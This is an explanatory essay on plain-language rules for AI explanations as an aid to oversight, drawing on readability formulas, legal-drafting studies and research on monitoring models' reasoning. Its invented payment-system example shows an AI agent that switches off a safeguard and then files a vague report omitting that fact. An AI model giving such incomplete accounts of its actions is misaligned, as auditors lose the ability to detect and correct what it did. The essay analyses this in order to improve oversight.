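# Plain-language requirements on AI explanations as a tool for oversight

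## What is a plain-language requirement on model explanations, and what is it meant to do?

A plain-language requirement is a rule, instruction or training reward that makes an AI system explain its answers and actions in words its auditor can read easily. The auditor is the person or weaker AI model that has to judge the system's output and cannot simply redo the work. The requirement is meant to stop the system from hiding errors or misconduct behind complexity, but simple wording may leave out something the auditor needs.

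The problem arises because the auditor has little time and often has less information than the system. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, describes audits lasting several hours and migrations of large code bases that the model carries out from start to finish with little oversight. A person returning to such a job may read only the summary. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw a comparison with courts, which earn trust partly by publishing clear written opinions supporting their decisions.

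Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text is the model's working, also known as its chain of thought or reasoning trace. The explanation is the finished text that the model gives an auditor to support or account for an answer or action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that information can be lost between the working and the explanation. A company that summarises the working may cut the hedges and changes of mind that would have shown an auditor how sure the model was. The final explanation may then be clear or persuasive at the expense of accuracy about the process. Li and colleagues argue this but did not test it, since their experiments cover only the model's internal activity and its raw working. But outside auditors of commercial models often have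 little more than summaries and final explanations to work from. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, left several such models out of their study because the companies release only summaries of the working.

### An invented example: the payment system

Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts through software as well as writing text, has changed a company's payment system. It switched off a check that used to hold unusual payments before the money left. Another team now looks at those payments the following day. Here are three reports the agent might write.

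> **Version A:** "Exception handling was consolidated to improve resilience, with validation of anomalous transactions deferred to downstream reconciliation."
>
> **Version B:** "I turned off the check that stops odd payments. Another team looks at them the next day."
>
> **Version C:** "I made the system handle errors better."

Version A could be entirely true. A payments engineer would probably notice the word "deferred" and ask whether the money now leaves before anyone looks, but an auditor with thirty reports to read and no background in payments probably would not. The same auditor learns at once from Version B, which is only one word longer, that a safeguard is off. Version C is as plain as B, but nobody could learn from it that the check ever existed. A readability formula, which estimates difficulty from features such as word and sentence length, would pass both B and C.

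B differs from A in content as well as wording, though. It leaves out the consolidation of exception handling and the stated reason for it, and it adds that a different team does the later review and that the review happens the next day. So whoever wrote B had to know what the agent had done and could not have worked from A alone.

Some AI systems already write reports of this general kind. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5's reports on its work state plainly what the model did, what it found and what it needs from the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) also says that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both write more clearly than the previous generation. These are a developer's descriptions of its own products, and they concern how the text reads, not whether its readers catch more faults.

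### Readable, checkable and faithful

An explanation is readable if the auditor can easily understand it, whether or not its content is right. It is checkable if it leads the auditor to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. It is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer or action. Readability and checkability depend on who the auditor is, but faithfulness depends only on how the text relates to the system that wrote it.

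Kirchner and colleagues formally define checkability as completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a helpful model's solutions are always correct and the checker always accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, even those by a model of the same family that is trying to fool it. No real checker meets either condition perfectly, so in practice they settle for high success rates on the helpful model's solutions and on a limited set of attacks.

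Version C fails the soundness half, which is easy to forget. An agent that really had improved error handling could write the same sentence, so an auditor who accepts it from the honest agent has no grounds for rejecting it from one that had not.

Each of the three properties can occur alone:

- Version C is readable. It is not checkable, and it is not a faithful account of what the agent did.
- Suppose a model recalls the answer to a mathematical question from its training data, then supplies a long proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. The auditor runs the program and learns whether the proof holds. The answer is checkable, provided the auditor can confirm that the theorem matches the question. But the auditor cannot read the proof, and it has nothing to do with how the model got the answer.
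- A complete record of every calculation inside the network would be faithful. No auditor could read it or use it to judge whether the answer was right.

The last two cases follow Kirchner and colleagues' distinction between explaining how a model reasoned and letting someone verify its answer. They note that either is possible without the other, and that an explanation of the reasoning can be arbitrarily complex.

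Li and colleagues provide evidence that these gaps matter in practice. They had language models analyse code for security flaws, then gave a jury of three other models the code, the working, the final answer and the reference answer. One analysis claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, caused a memory overflow when they appeared in the middle of the input. The jury accepted this unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copy cannot exceed the measured space. Across the three models under study, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It had the information it needed to catch the errors, but a plausible explanation was enough to convince it.

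In a separate experiment, the same group used an automated monitor to detect whether a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor was correct on a small set of cases, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore left open whether the model's written working was faithful. A simple rule using only the final answer did just as well, so the working may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success.

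AI researchers often use "legibility" for more than one of these properties, and Roytburg and colleagues criticize earlier work for defining it inconsistently. Kirchner and colleagues use it to mean checkability, which is whether a weaker checker can tell good solutions from bad ones. Others use it to mean readability, which is whether a human can read and follow the text, and some of them ask an AI judge to estimate this. Shortness is a poor substitute for either property. In an example from Roytburg and colleagues, the working "the answer is 5" is as short as possible, with no repetition or backtracking, but gives a weaker reader nothing to use.

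### The forms a requirement can take

The easiest form to impose is an instruction in the prompt. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recommended asking models to explain things in ASD-STE100, or Simplified Technical English, a restricted English that the European aerospace industry developed for aircraft maintenance manuals. The Chinese blogger 恶人笔记, in *AI大神Karpathy最新洞察*, lists its main rules: about 900 approved words with one meaning each, short sentences, the active voice, and one instruction per sentence. Where the full standard is too strict, Karpathy suggests asking for 80 percent of it. An instruction leaves both the content and the wording to the model under audit, so the agent in the payment example could obey it by writing either B or C.

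Rewriting an explanation after the fact separates the two jobs. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which one model produces an answer and a justification, and a second step rewrites the justification while the answer stays fixed. The rewriting prompts include one for simpler language and less redundancy. For everyday use, Dodaios's *ste80-humanizer* is an add-on for AI agents that rewrites text most of the way to ASD-STE100. This form is weak because a rewriter can work only with what it receives. It might turn Version A into something close to B, or into C, but it could never recover B from C.

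A training reward changes what the model writes by default. Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, which rewarded a model for mathematical solutions that were correct and that a smaller model found convincing. The resulting model was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone. They call the lost accuracy a legibility tax, where legibility means how easily a solution can be checked, not how easily it can be read. If a reward measures only short words and short sentences, Version C gets the same reward as Version B, and C is safer for the agent to write.

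The last form is a legal duty on the company or agency that uses the system. American lenders, for example, already have to give reasons when they refuse credit. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a broader model, but it was never binding. It calls for notices and explanations at a reading level that suits the audience. It also calls for explanations to accurately reflect the factors behind the decision, treats this as separate from readability, and allows simplification only where it is scientifically supportable.

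### Is complexity cover or content?

Recent models write in ways that people find hard to process. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine leading models with human writers. All nine used rare word sequences more often than the humans did, and more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail". The effect of a plain-language requirement depends on why the writing is difficult and what else is lost when the difficulty is removed.

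On one account, complex wording is obfuscation, meaning that it serves to keep the reader from noticing something. Version A fits this account well, because its only indication that a safeguard is off is a subordinate phrase made of abstract nouns. If most difficult explanations are like that, a plain rewrite should lose few claims, because the hard words added little meaning. Auditors should then catch more errors.

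On the rival account, an explanation's complexity carries part of its meaning. "Reconciliation," for example, names a specific procedure for comparing two sets of payment records, and that meaning is lost if a rewrite says "looks at them." Specialist vocabulary is full of such distinctions. If most difficult explanations depend on them, a plain rewrite should drop claims. Error detection should then stay flat or get worse, because the auditor has fewer specific statements to test and the smoother text is easier to believe.

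Clark and colleagues suspect a cause that fits neither account, which is that much of the difficulty is a by-product of training. Developers reward models for right answers in mathematics and coding, where dense text is no handicap. To test the idea, they trained a model with a penalty for length and no reward for concealment. The model learned to pick the shorter of two equivalent constructions, and the habit spread to constructions that the training had not touched. The difficulty also doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of capability, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty.

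Clark and colleagues also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back. The resulting paraphrases had fewer of most of these features, which suggests that easier wording for the same content was usually available. This inference holds only to the extent that the translation kept the meaning, and technical terms were probably the most likely to change meaning. If the by-product explanation is right, plain rewriting should lose few claims, but it may not help auditors detect many more errors, since it would help only where they missed errors because of awkward wording.

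Separating these possibilities requires two measurements on the same texts. The experimenter collects answers already known to be right or wrong, keeps each answer fixed, and prepares a difficult and a plain version of its explanation. The experimenter then measures what share of the original claims survive in the plain version, and how accurately auditors judge the answers with each version. If most claims survive and auditors judge the answers more accurately with the plain version, the result would favour the cover account. Lost claims with no gain in accuracy would favour the content account. Auditors might also do better with fewer claims if the missing ones were clutter, which would be a mixed result.

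Detection needs careful measurement. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, an auditor who accepts everything will be right 90 percent of the time and will never catch an error. Zhu and colleagues built their measure of error verifiability, meaning how far an explanation helps a reader tell correct answers from incorrect ones, to avoid this trap. They sort the answers into right and wrong ones, then split each group by whether the auditor judged the answer correctly without seeing any explanation. The score is the plain average of the auditor's accuracy in the four groups once the explanation is available:

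*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>)

Here FP is the number of wrong answers the auditor at first accepted, TN the number of wrong answers it rejected, FN the number of right answers it rejected, and TP the number of right answers it accepted. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who accepts everything scores 0.5, and so does one who rejects everything. This matters because a change of wording could make auditors reject more answers overall without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

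An experiment on plain language could vary the wording of explanations in the same way that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) varied accounts of how an assistant had done its work. The researchers asked five language models to act as overseers on 19 compliance-style tasks. In each task, the assistant recommended an option that was either correct or contained a planted error. The researchers held the answer and the evidence fixed while they varied the account, and collected 4,560 judgments in total.

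The experiment would also need to compare honest mistakes with cases where the system has something to hide. Planted errors alone cannot show whether difficult wording is more common around misconduct, as the cover account implies. The experimenter would also have to say who the auditor is, since Version A is plain enough to a payments engineer. Results about "plain" explanations mean little until the experimenter specifies how well the readers read.

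## How is an auditor's reading level measured, and what do the measures miss?

People usually specify a reading level with a readability formula, which gives a score or a US school grade. Formulas are easy to apply, and two people who use the same one on a text should get about the same result. Duffy and U'Ren reported in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (1982) that by 1979, two thirds of the American states that required clear writing in consumer documents used a formula score as the test.

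### Three formulas

Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, developed his Reading Ease score in the early 1940s. Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, gives it as:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

On Flesch's scale, a higher score means an easier text, and he set 60 as the minimum for plain English. His samples range from 92 for comics to minus 6 for the Internal Revenue Code. He reasoned that readers must hold a sentence's ideas in mind until it ends, and that prefixes and suffixes give them more to process. His first formula counted prefixes and suffixes, but he later switched to syllables, which are easier to count and gave about the same results.

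The US Navy wanted a version that gave a school grade directly. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, produced what people now call the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

To get these weights, the researchers gave 531 Navy trainees a standard reading test. Each trainee then read nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals, with every fifth word removed, and tried to fill in the blanks. The researchers set a passage's grade at the reading level where half the trainees could restore at least 35 percent of the missing words. They then used regression to find the weights that best predicted those grades from sentence length and syllable count. People now apply the formula to almost any English text, but it was fitted to Navy trainees, most of them with less than six months of service,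 reading manuals on topics such as pipe repair and saluting.

The third formula is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning, an American businessman in newspaper and textbook publishing, introduced in 1952:

Fog = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The Fog index estimates the years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text. According to Efretuei and Hussainey's *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, it is the main readability measure in studies of whether companies obscure bad results in their annual reports.

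Here are the scores for the three reports on the payment system from the previous section. Version A uses a lot of jargon, Version B says plainly that the check is off, and Version C says only that the system handles errors better.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Fog index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 1 | 41 | −26.2 | 20.9 | 23.9 |
| B | 17 | 2 | 20 | 98.7 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
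| C | 7 | 1 | 11 | 66.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

For Version A, the Flesch-Kincaid calculation is 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × (41 ÷ 16) − 15.59, which comes to 20.9. (This counts "resilience" as three syllables, following Flesch's rule that the shorter pronunciation wins.)

A grade-8 limit would reject A and pass both B and C. Flesch-Kincaid puts C four grades above B because four of C's seven words have two syllables. The Fog index instead puts C below B, because B contains the three-syllable word "another" and C has no word that long. Scores for such short texts are rough, and Gunning's method calls for a passage of about 100 words. But an agent could easily write 100 words in the style of Version C, and the longer sample would not reveal what the agent had left out.

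### How far off the grades are

Kincaid and colleagues wrote that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but on nine of their own 18 passages, the new Flesch-Kincaid formula differed by more than two grades from the level set by trainees' performance. A passage on when to salute tested at grade 5.8, but the formula gave 9.3. A passage on how rope is made tested at 16.1, but the formula gave 11.8. The formula was fitted to these same passages, so its errors on other kinds of text are probably no smaller. A strict grade-8 limit would have rejected the saluting passage, even though readers well below that level could follow it.

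This matters less if the formula is used only as a rough screen for many documents. DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, defends that use with a study of 107 sets of instructions for children's car seats. Their average level was the tenth grade, which is too difficult for 80 percent of American adults. That average is useful even if each individual grade is off by a couple of years. DuBay grants, though, that the study did not look at the instructions' design, organisation or completeness, and completeness is the difference between Version B and Version C.

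### What the counts leave out

Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, list sources of difficulty that formulas measure only indirectly or not at all, including how well the sentences connect, how many inferences the reader has to make and how much background knowledge the text assumes. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) add the organisation of ideas and the page layout. Shuffling the sentences of an explanation would not change its score on any of the three formulas.

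Technical vocabulary can make a syllable-based grade too high or too low. "Reconciliation" has six syllables and raises the grade sharply, but a payments engineer reads it without effort. "Race", "fork" and "hash" have one syllable each, but an auditor from another field would not guess their meanings in software.

The connections between sentences matter most when an explanation has to support a conclusion. Bruce and colleagues give an example from a school reading series, where an editor had adapted a passage to fit readability formulas. In the original, a burned tree with enough time before the next fire "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark" over the damage. The adapted version ends the sentence after "wounds" and adds a new one, "It will grow new bark over the burned part." That change lowers the text's Flesch-Kincaid level from grade 8.3 to grade 3.3, but the reader now has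 to infer that growing bark is how the tree heals, which the original stated outright.

The same edit can remove the part of an explanation that an auditor most needs to test. Suppose an agent writes, "The payment is safe because the second team can recall it." The auditor can ask whether the team can recall a payment, and whether that is enough to make it safe. If the agent instead writes, "The payment is safe. The second team can recall it," the grade falls from 4.8 to 1.7, but the agent no longer says that the payment is safe because of the recall. An auditor who later finds that recalls often fail has a weaker case that the agent misled anyone.

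This kind of editing is an obvious way to pass. Flesch advised writers who wanted a better score to "sprinkle periods" over their text, and Kincaid and colleagues acknowledged that cutting sentences in two is fairly simple. Bruce and colleagues therefore hold that a formula is valid only for text that is "honestly written", meaning that the writer was trying to communicate rather than satisfy the formula. A model that must stay under a grade limit, or that is trained with a reward for low grades, does not meet that condition.

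### Does a lower grade improve understanding?

Duffy and U'Ren rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test with more common words and simpler sentences. They did not simply substitute any short word that fit. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 11.5 to 5.5. Over a thousand Navy recruits then read either the originals or one of three rewritten sets, with simpler words, simpler sentences, or both.

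Most of the gains were small. When recruits could study the questions before reading, simpler words raised the average score from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, and simpler sentences did not help. Under time pressure, simpler words raised the weaker readers' scores from 26.0 to 30.7 percent. On a fill-in-the-blank test, scores were 1.5 percentage points higher for the fully simplified passages than for the originals, which was not statistically significant. The only sizeable improvement, about 13 percent, came when weaker readers had to answer from memory, and it too came from the simpler words, even though they had lowered the grade level least.

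Duffy and U'Ren also compared the passages within each set. In three of the four sets, recruits answered more questions correctly on passages with easier scores. Comprehension was therefore generally better on passages with lower grades, but lowering a given passage's grade did little to improve it. They suggest this is because a conscientious writer uses simple words, organises the material well and gives examples. A formula detects the simple words, so an editor who changes only those gets a better score without the other benefits.

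Despite this result, Version B may still be easier than Version A. Duffy and U'Ren accept that simplification can help readers who don't know much of the vocabulary, such as a non-specialist reading "downstream reconciliation". Simpler words also helped most when readers had to rely on memory, as an auditor comparing thirty reports does. But their finding is a reason to doubt that the size of a change in grade shows how much an auditor has gained.

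### One level for all auditors?

A school grade describes general reading skill but not what the reader already knows about the subject. That knowledge can reverse the effect of a change in wording.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues, 1996), which studied cohesion, the wording that ties a text together, such as connecting words, repeated nouns in place of pronouns, and sentences that state the topic. In the first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text. They understood more when the text had a clear overall structure and fuller explanations. The second experiment used four versions, which varied the links between neighbouring sentences separately from the links to the overall topic. Students who knew little biology did best with the most cohesive text. Those who knew more did better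 with the least cohesive text on inference and problem-solving tasks, but not on simple recall. The paper's explanation is that gaps in the text made knowledgeable readers work out the connections themselves, which deepened their understanding.

This suggests avoiding short, choppy sentences for novices. Connecting words and background explanation help novices but make sentences longer, which can raise a text's measured grade level. In later work on fourth-graders, McNamara found that adding connecting words without explanation was unlikely to be enough for young readers with a challenging text.

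The finding about experts is harder to apply to auditing. A biology student who fills a gap in a textbook from prior knowledge is usually right, because the textbook describes how things normally work. An auditor who fills a gap in an agent's report will also tend to assume that the normal thing happened, which is a poor assumption if the agent did something unusual. An expert auditor therefore probably needs the connections spelled out too.

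Guidance that helps a novice can hinder an expert, a broader pattern that educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003) attributes this to limited working memory. Experts already have a mental framework for the task, and matching redundant guidance against it takes up some of that memory. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) tested the idea on 93 students learning statistical data analysis. The effect appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, described in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Novices learned more with extra help on average, and more knowledgeable learners did better with less.

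All of this research measured learning rather than error detection, but it still makes a single reading level for all auditors hard to defend. Explanations written for the public make a payments engineer read through familiar material and may omit the exact term the engineer would have found most informative, while the public learns nothing from explanations written for the engineer.

Some of this conflict is avoidable. Version B could end, "Another team looks at them the next day, during reconciliation." The non-specialist loses nothing, and the engineer learns which procedure is now used. The Flesch-Kincaid grade rises from 1.6 to 5.5, still well under a grade-8 limit. This works for one term in a short report, but with twenty terms the writer would probably have to prepare separate versions, and someone would have to check that they agreed.

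### Testing real readers

The alternative to a formula is to test the explanation on people like the intended auditor. Kincaid and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank method, known as a cloze test, is the easiest to prepare because nobody has to write questions. They treat a score of 35 to 40 percent as equivalent to about 75 percent on multiple-choice questions. But a cloze test measures how well readers can predict the wording. Readers could probably restore most of the missing words in Version C and still not know that the check was off.

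Comprehension questions can do better if they are written from a record of what the agent did. Questions based only on the explanation cannot expose an omission, because they will leave out the same fact. In the payment example, a good question would be, "Can an unusual payment now go out before anyone has reviewed it?" Most readers of Version B should say yes, while readers of Version C would have to guess. Some people should answer without seeing any explanation, since Duffy and U'Ren note that people can answer many reading-test questions at better than chance without reading the passage.

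A time limit brings the test closer to an auditor's working conditions. In Duffy and U'Ren's timed experiment, half the recruits never reached the last ten questions. An auditor with one afternoon to read thirty reports may also run out of time, and may read too fast to understand an explanation that would be clear on a slow reading.

The drawback is that testing readers takes a lot of time and money. The Navy was adding or revising 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year, and Duffy and U'Ren thought it impractical to test readers on all of them. AI systems produce far more text, so tests with people could cover only a sample.

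### Can a model write to a chosen level?

Language models can lower the reading grade of a technical text. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output of explainable-AI methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. In one case, the model predicts whether a person earns more than the median income, and the raw output is a set of scores for inputs such as working hours and occupation.

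One language model, the explainer, turns these scores into prose. A second, the verifier, checks the prose against the original scores for contradictions, omissions and invented causes, then accepts or rejects it. A rejected explanation goes back to the explainer with the problems the verifier found, for up to ten rounds.

The raw outputs averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 21.79, which the three explainers lowered to 12.94, 13.00 and 14.54. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the formula was fitted to ordinary prose and the raw outputs are mostly labels and numbers. The final grades are easier to interpret, and even the best is almost five grades above a grade-8 limit. Mermigkis and colleagues report no target grade and tested no human readers, so the study shows that models can make such material easier to read by the formula's measure, but not whether they can reach a chosen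 grade.

The verifier compares the text with its source, which no readability formula can do. The researchers manually checked the best explainer's 940 explanations and found 209 wrong. The best verifier judged 95 percent of the 940 correctly. According to the paper's text, it blocked 164 of the 209 faulty ones, although the detailed counts imply 182. Another verifier caught only 9 of the 209 but still scored 76 percent for accuracy, because most of the explanations were sound. Even a perfect verifier would establish only that the prose matched the scores, not whether the scores faithfully described the model.

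*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) tested finer control by having five model configurations from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from a college student to a senior researcher. It rejected the Flesch-Kincaid score as unreliable and measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. The best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, increased jargon at every step up in level for 46 percent of the questions. GPT-5.1 did so for 5 percent. The models separated the college student from the junior doctoral student fairly reliably, but at the higher levels they often made the text simpler as the audience became more expert. With a wider range of audiences, from a child to an expert, the best result rose to 80 percent. Current models may do better.

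Neither study asked a model to write at a specific numerical grade level. A developer could probably make a model reach one by having a program score each draft and return it until it passed, but the model would then be writing to satisfy the readability formula.

Panigrahi and August also interviewed 16 people who had used a slider to change the level of a model's answers. When they moved it towards simpler text, all 16 wanted less jargon, and 13 also wanted less information. The researchers therefore treated having fewer facts in a simpler version as a success. That may suit someone exploring an unfamiliar science, but an auditor who asks for a simpler report could end up not being told that the check is off.

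## Does exact meaning need difficult prose? Evidence from law and technical manuals

An auditor who asks for plainer wording may get fewer facts, either because the writer was careless or because plainer words can't express the same meaning. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether plain wording can be as exact, because a small change in a contract's wording can affect who owes a lot of money. Aircraft manufacturers had to find a practical answer because a mechanic who misreads a manual can cause an accident. Researchers in both fields have run experiments in which people read difficult and plain versions of a text that were meant to say the same thing.

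### The plain-language movement

Readers have complained about legal prose for centuries, but the American plain-language movement took off around 1972, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. President Richard Nixon ordered the Federal Register, which publishes the government's rules and notices, to use "layman's terms". New York passed the first state law on plain consumer contracts in 1977, and in 1978 President Jimmy Carter ordered federal regulations to be "as simple and clear as possible". The Securities and Exchange Commission later adopted a plain English rule for company disclosures. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write documents that are clear, concise, well organised and suited to their subject and audience.

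WordRake, which sells editing software, counts at least 998 plain-language laws across the United States. Under some of these laws, a company that doesn't comply may be fined, or its document may be void. New York and Florida require insurance policies to reach a minimum score on Flesch's Reading Ease formula.

The International Organization for Standardization took a different approach in its 2023 plain-language standard, under which a text is plain if its intended readers can find what they need, understand it and use it. Version C of the payment report would pass Flesch's test for plain English but fail this one because it leaves out the switched-off check.

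### The dispute over precision

Defenders of traditional drafting argue that difficult wording often has a settled meaning. Jeremy Telman, a law professor at Oklahoma City University, told Scientific American that courts may already have tested an odd-looking phrase, so a lawyer who changes it is "rolling the dice" on how a judge will read the new one. Eric Martínez, a lawyer and cognitive scientist who led the main experiments on legalese, replied that if the wording were bulletproof, the contract might never have gone to court. But a phrase can be unclear until a court rules on it and safe afterwards. Still, courts can have settled only the more common phrases. The University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.1 percent of contracts end in litigation.

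Another argument for long sentences is that they keep a rule and its exceptions together. Suppose the manual for a payment system reads, "The system releases payments under $500 unless the account is new." A plain rewrite might be, "The system releases payments under $500. It holds payments from new accounts." Each sentence is easier to read, but the two contradict each other when a new account makes a $300 payment. An editor who notices the problem can fix it by writing, "The system holds all payments from new accounts. It releases other payments if they are under $500." Short sentences can therefore express the rule exactly, but only if someone checks how they fit together.

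A plainer word can also change how much a claim covers. "Landlord" can replace "lessor" in a lease for a flat, but not in one for a car. Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson (2016), in *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension*, give an example from a plain-English website. The website takes a sentence that calls "high-quality learning environments" a precondition for the "facilitation and enhancement of the on-going learning process" and replaces it with "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly." Jahchan and her colleagues, who were designing cockpit messages for Airbus, object that learning environments also include universities and home-schooling, and that the replacement drops the idea of a continuing process. The original writer may have meant only schools, but an editor who has only the sentence cannot know that.

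Reformers reply that most of the difficulty comes from habit, and that a good rewrite can keep every term. One of their examples, in MIT's account of the research, is a sentence from a contract about severance pay. It starts with "any payment or benefit by the Company" and then defines the term "Total Payments" before it reaches its verb. The rewrite states the whole rule first and puts the definition in separate sentences. It keeps legal words such as "hereinafter" and "hereof", so the gain comes from the new order.

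Linguists call the original arrangement centre-embedding. One clause sits in the middle of another, and the reader has to remember the first half until the rest arrives. Here are two sentences about the payment system:

> The check that the agent switched off held unusual payments.
>
> The agent switched off the check that held unusual payments.

Both sentences contain the same ten words, so the Flesch-Kincaid formula and the Fog index give them the same score. The sentence that begins "The check" is centre-embedded, because "that the agent switched off" separates "the check" from its verb. It also mentions the switching-off only in passing, whereas the sentence that begins "The agent" makes it the main point, as an auditor would want.

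### How much of the difficulty is in the writing?

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) tested the reformers' claim in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*. They first compared contracts with other kinds of English, such as newspaper articles, film scripts and academic papers, in a collection of about 10 million words. Contracts had far more centre-embedded clauses, rare jargon, passive verbs and unusual capital letters. The investment writer Klement, summarising a chart in the paper, reports that more than 70 percent of sentences in contracts have centre-embedding, compared with about 30 percent in academic texts.

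The researchers then ran two experiments with 184 people in total, who read contract extracts with and without these features. People, even experienced readers, remembered and understood less when the features were present. Centre-embedded clauses harmed recall more than the other features. An earlier experiment, *What did I sign?*, also found no sign that legalese hindered people with more language experience any less, although they understood more overall.

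The paper's title claims slightly more than this design can support. Both versions of an extract contained the same legal concepts, so the gap between them measures how much difficulty the writing adds. Any difficulty from the concepts themselves remains in the plain version. Similarly, an auditor who has never heard of reconciliation would still need to learn what it is, even after the best possible rewrite of Version A.

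The finding about centre-embedding may also matter less for AI reports than for contracts. Version A has no centre-embedded clause. It is difficult because of its abstract nouns and a passive verb, "was consolidated", that leaves out who did the work. *What did I sign?* found that passives harmed recall less than centre-embedding did. But an auditor usually needs to know who did what, and a recall test may not detect the harm of leaving that out.

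### Do lawyers need legalese?

The case for legalese would be stronger if lawyers found it as clear as plain English, since they write contracts and argue over them. As Scientific American reports, the same researchers gave 105 American attorneys contract extracts in both styles for *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), then tested how much they remembered and understood. The attorneys did better than laypeople overall, but they too did worse on the legalese.

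Another group of attorneys judged the plain versions of the extracts to be of higher quality, more likely to get a client's signature and no less enforceable. The researchers concluded that lawyers write legalese out of convenience and tradition, mostly by copying old templates, and not because they prefer it.

McNamara and colleagues found that students who knew some biology learned more from a text that left gaps for them to fill. The attorneys' results suggest that experts still benefit from sentences that are easy to follow, though they may not need every term explained.

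### What "the same content" meant

These results depend on whether the plain extracts had the same content as the difficult ones. The researchers drafted each pair to be equivalent in meaning, and the enforceability ratings are weak outside evidence that they succeeded. Two clauses can be equally enforceable but differ in meaning, for example if one gives a customer 30 days to pay and the other gives 60. The attorneys also did not see the two versions of a passage side by side, which would have made a missing condition easier to spot.

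Ken Adams, who trains lawyers to write clearer contracts, raises a more serious objection in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. He examined a published pair of extracts and found none of the phrases that lawyers argue over, such as "time of the essence" and "consequential damages". Many lawyers believe that these phrases have legal effects of their own, so replacing them might have changed the meaning and made the comparison unfair. Because the two versions had to match in content, the experiment did not test the cases where precision is most disputed.

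Adams also thinks the legalese was unusually bad. It used the word "scienter", which he found in only 13 of the contracts companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". The benefit from plain wording might have been smaller in an experiment with more typical contracts.

Neither objection overturns the main result. Routine wording usually has a plain version, and lawyers accept it. The experiments provide little evidence either way about contested terms.

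AI reports have contested terms too. When an agent writes that it "tested" a change, that could mean it ran one example or the full set of tests. Replacing "tested" with "checked" doesn't make the sentence clearer. The auditor needs the agent to say which tests it ran, and plain words are enough for that.

### Where the convoluted wording comes from

If laws are convoluted because their content demands it, people should write the same content in about the same way whether or not the text is official. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) tested this in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*. In their first experiment, 200 members of the public each wrote eight short texts about crimes such as arson, bribery and drunk driving. They wrote some as a lawmaker drafting a law against the crime, and others as a fiction writer telling a story about someone who committed it and was punished. Centre-embedded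 clauses appeared in 48.1 percent of sentences in the laws and 5.8 percent in the stories.

Stories and rules differ in many ways, so the second experiment used a closer comparison. Eighty people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of the law for foreign visitors, working from the same kind of details about guilt and punishment. The rates were 54.6 percent for the laws and 25.7 percent for the descriptions.

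The first experiment also tested whether sentences become convoluted because drafters repeatedly edit them to add new conditions. For half the texts, participants wrote a draft from a short description of the crime, then revised it to add details. The sentences in these texts were not significantly more convoluted than those in texts written with all the details from the start.

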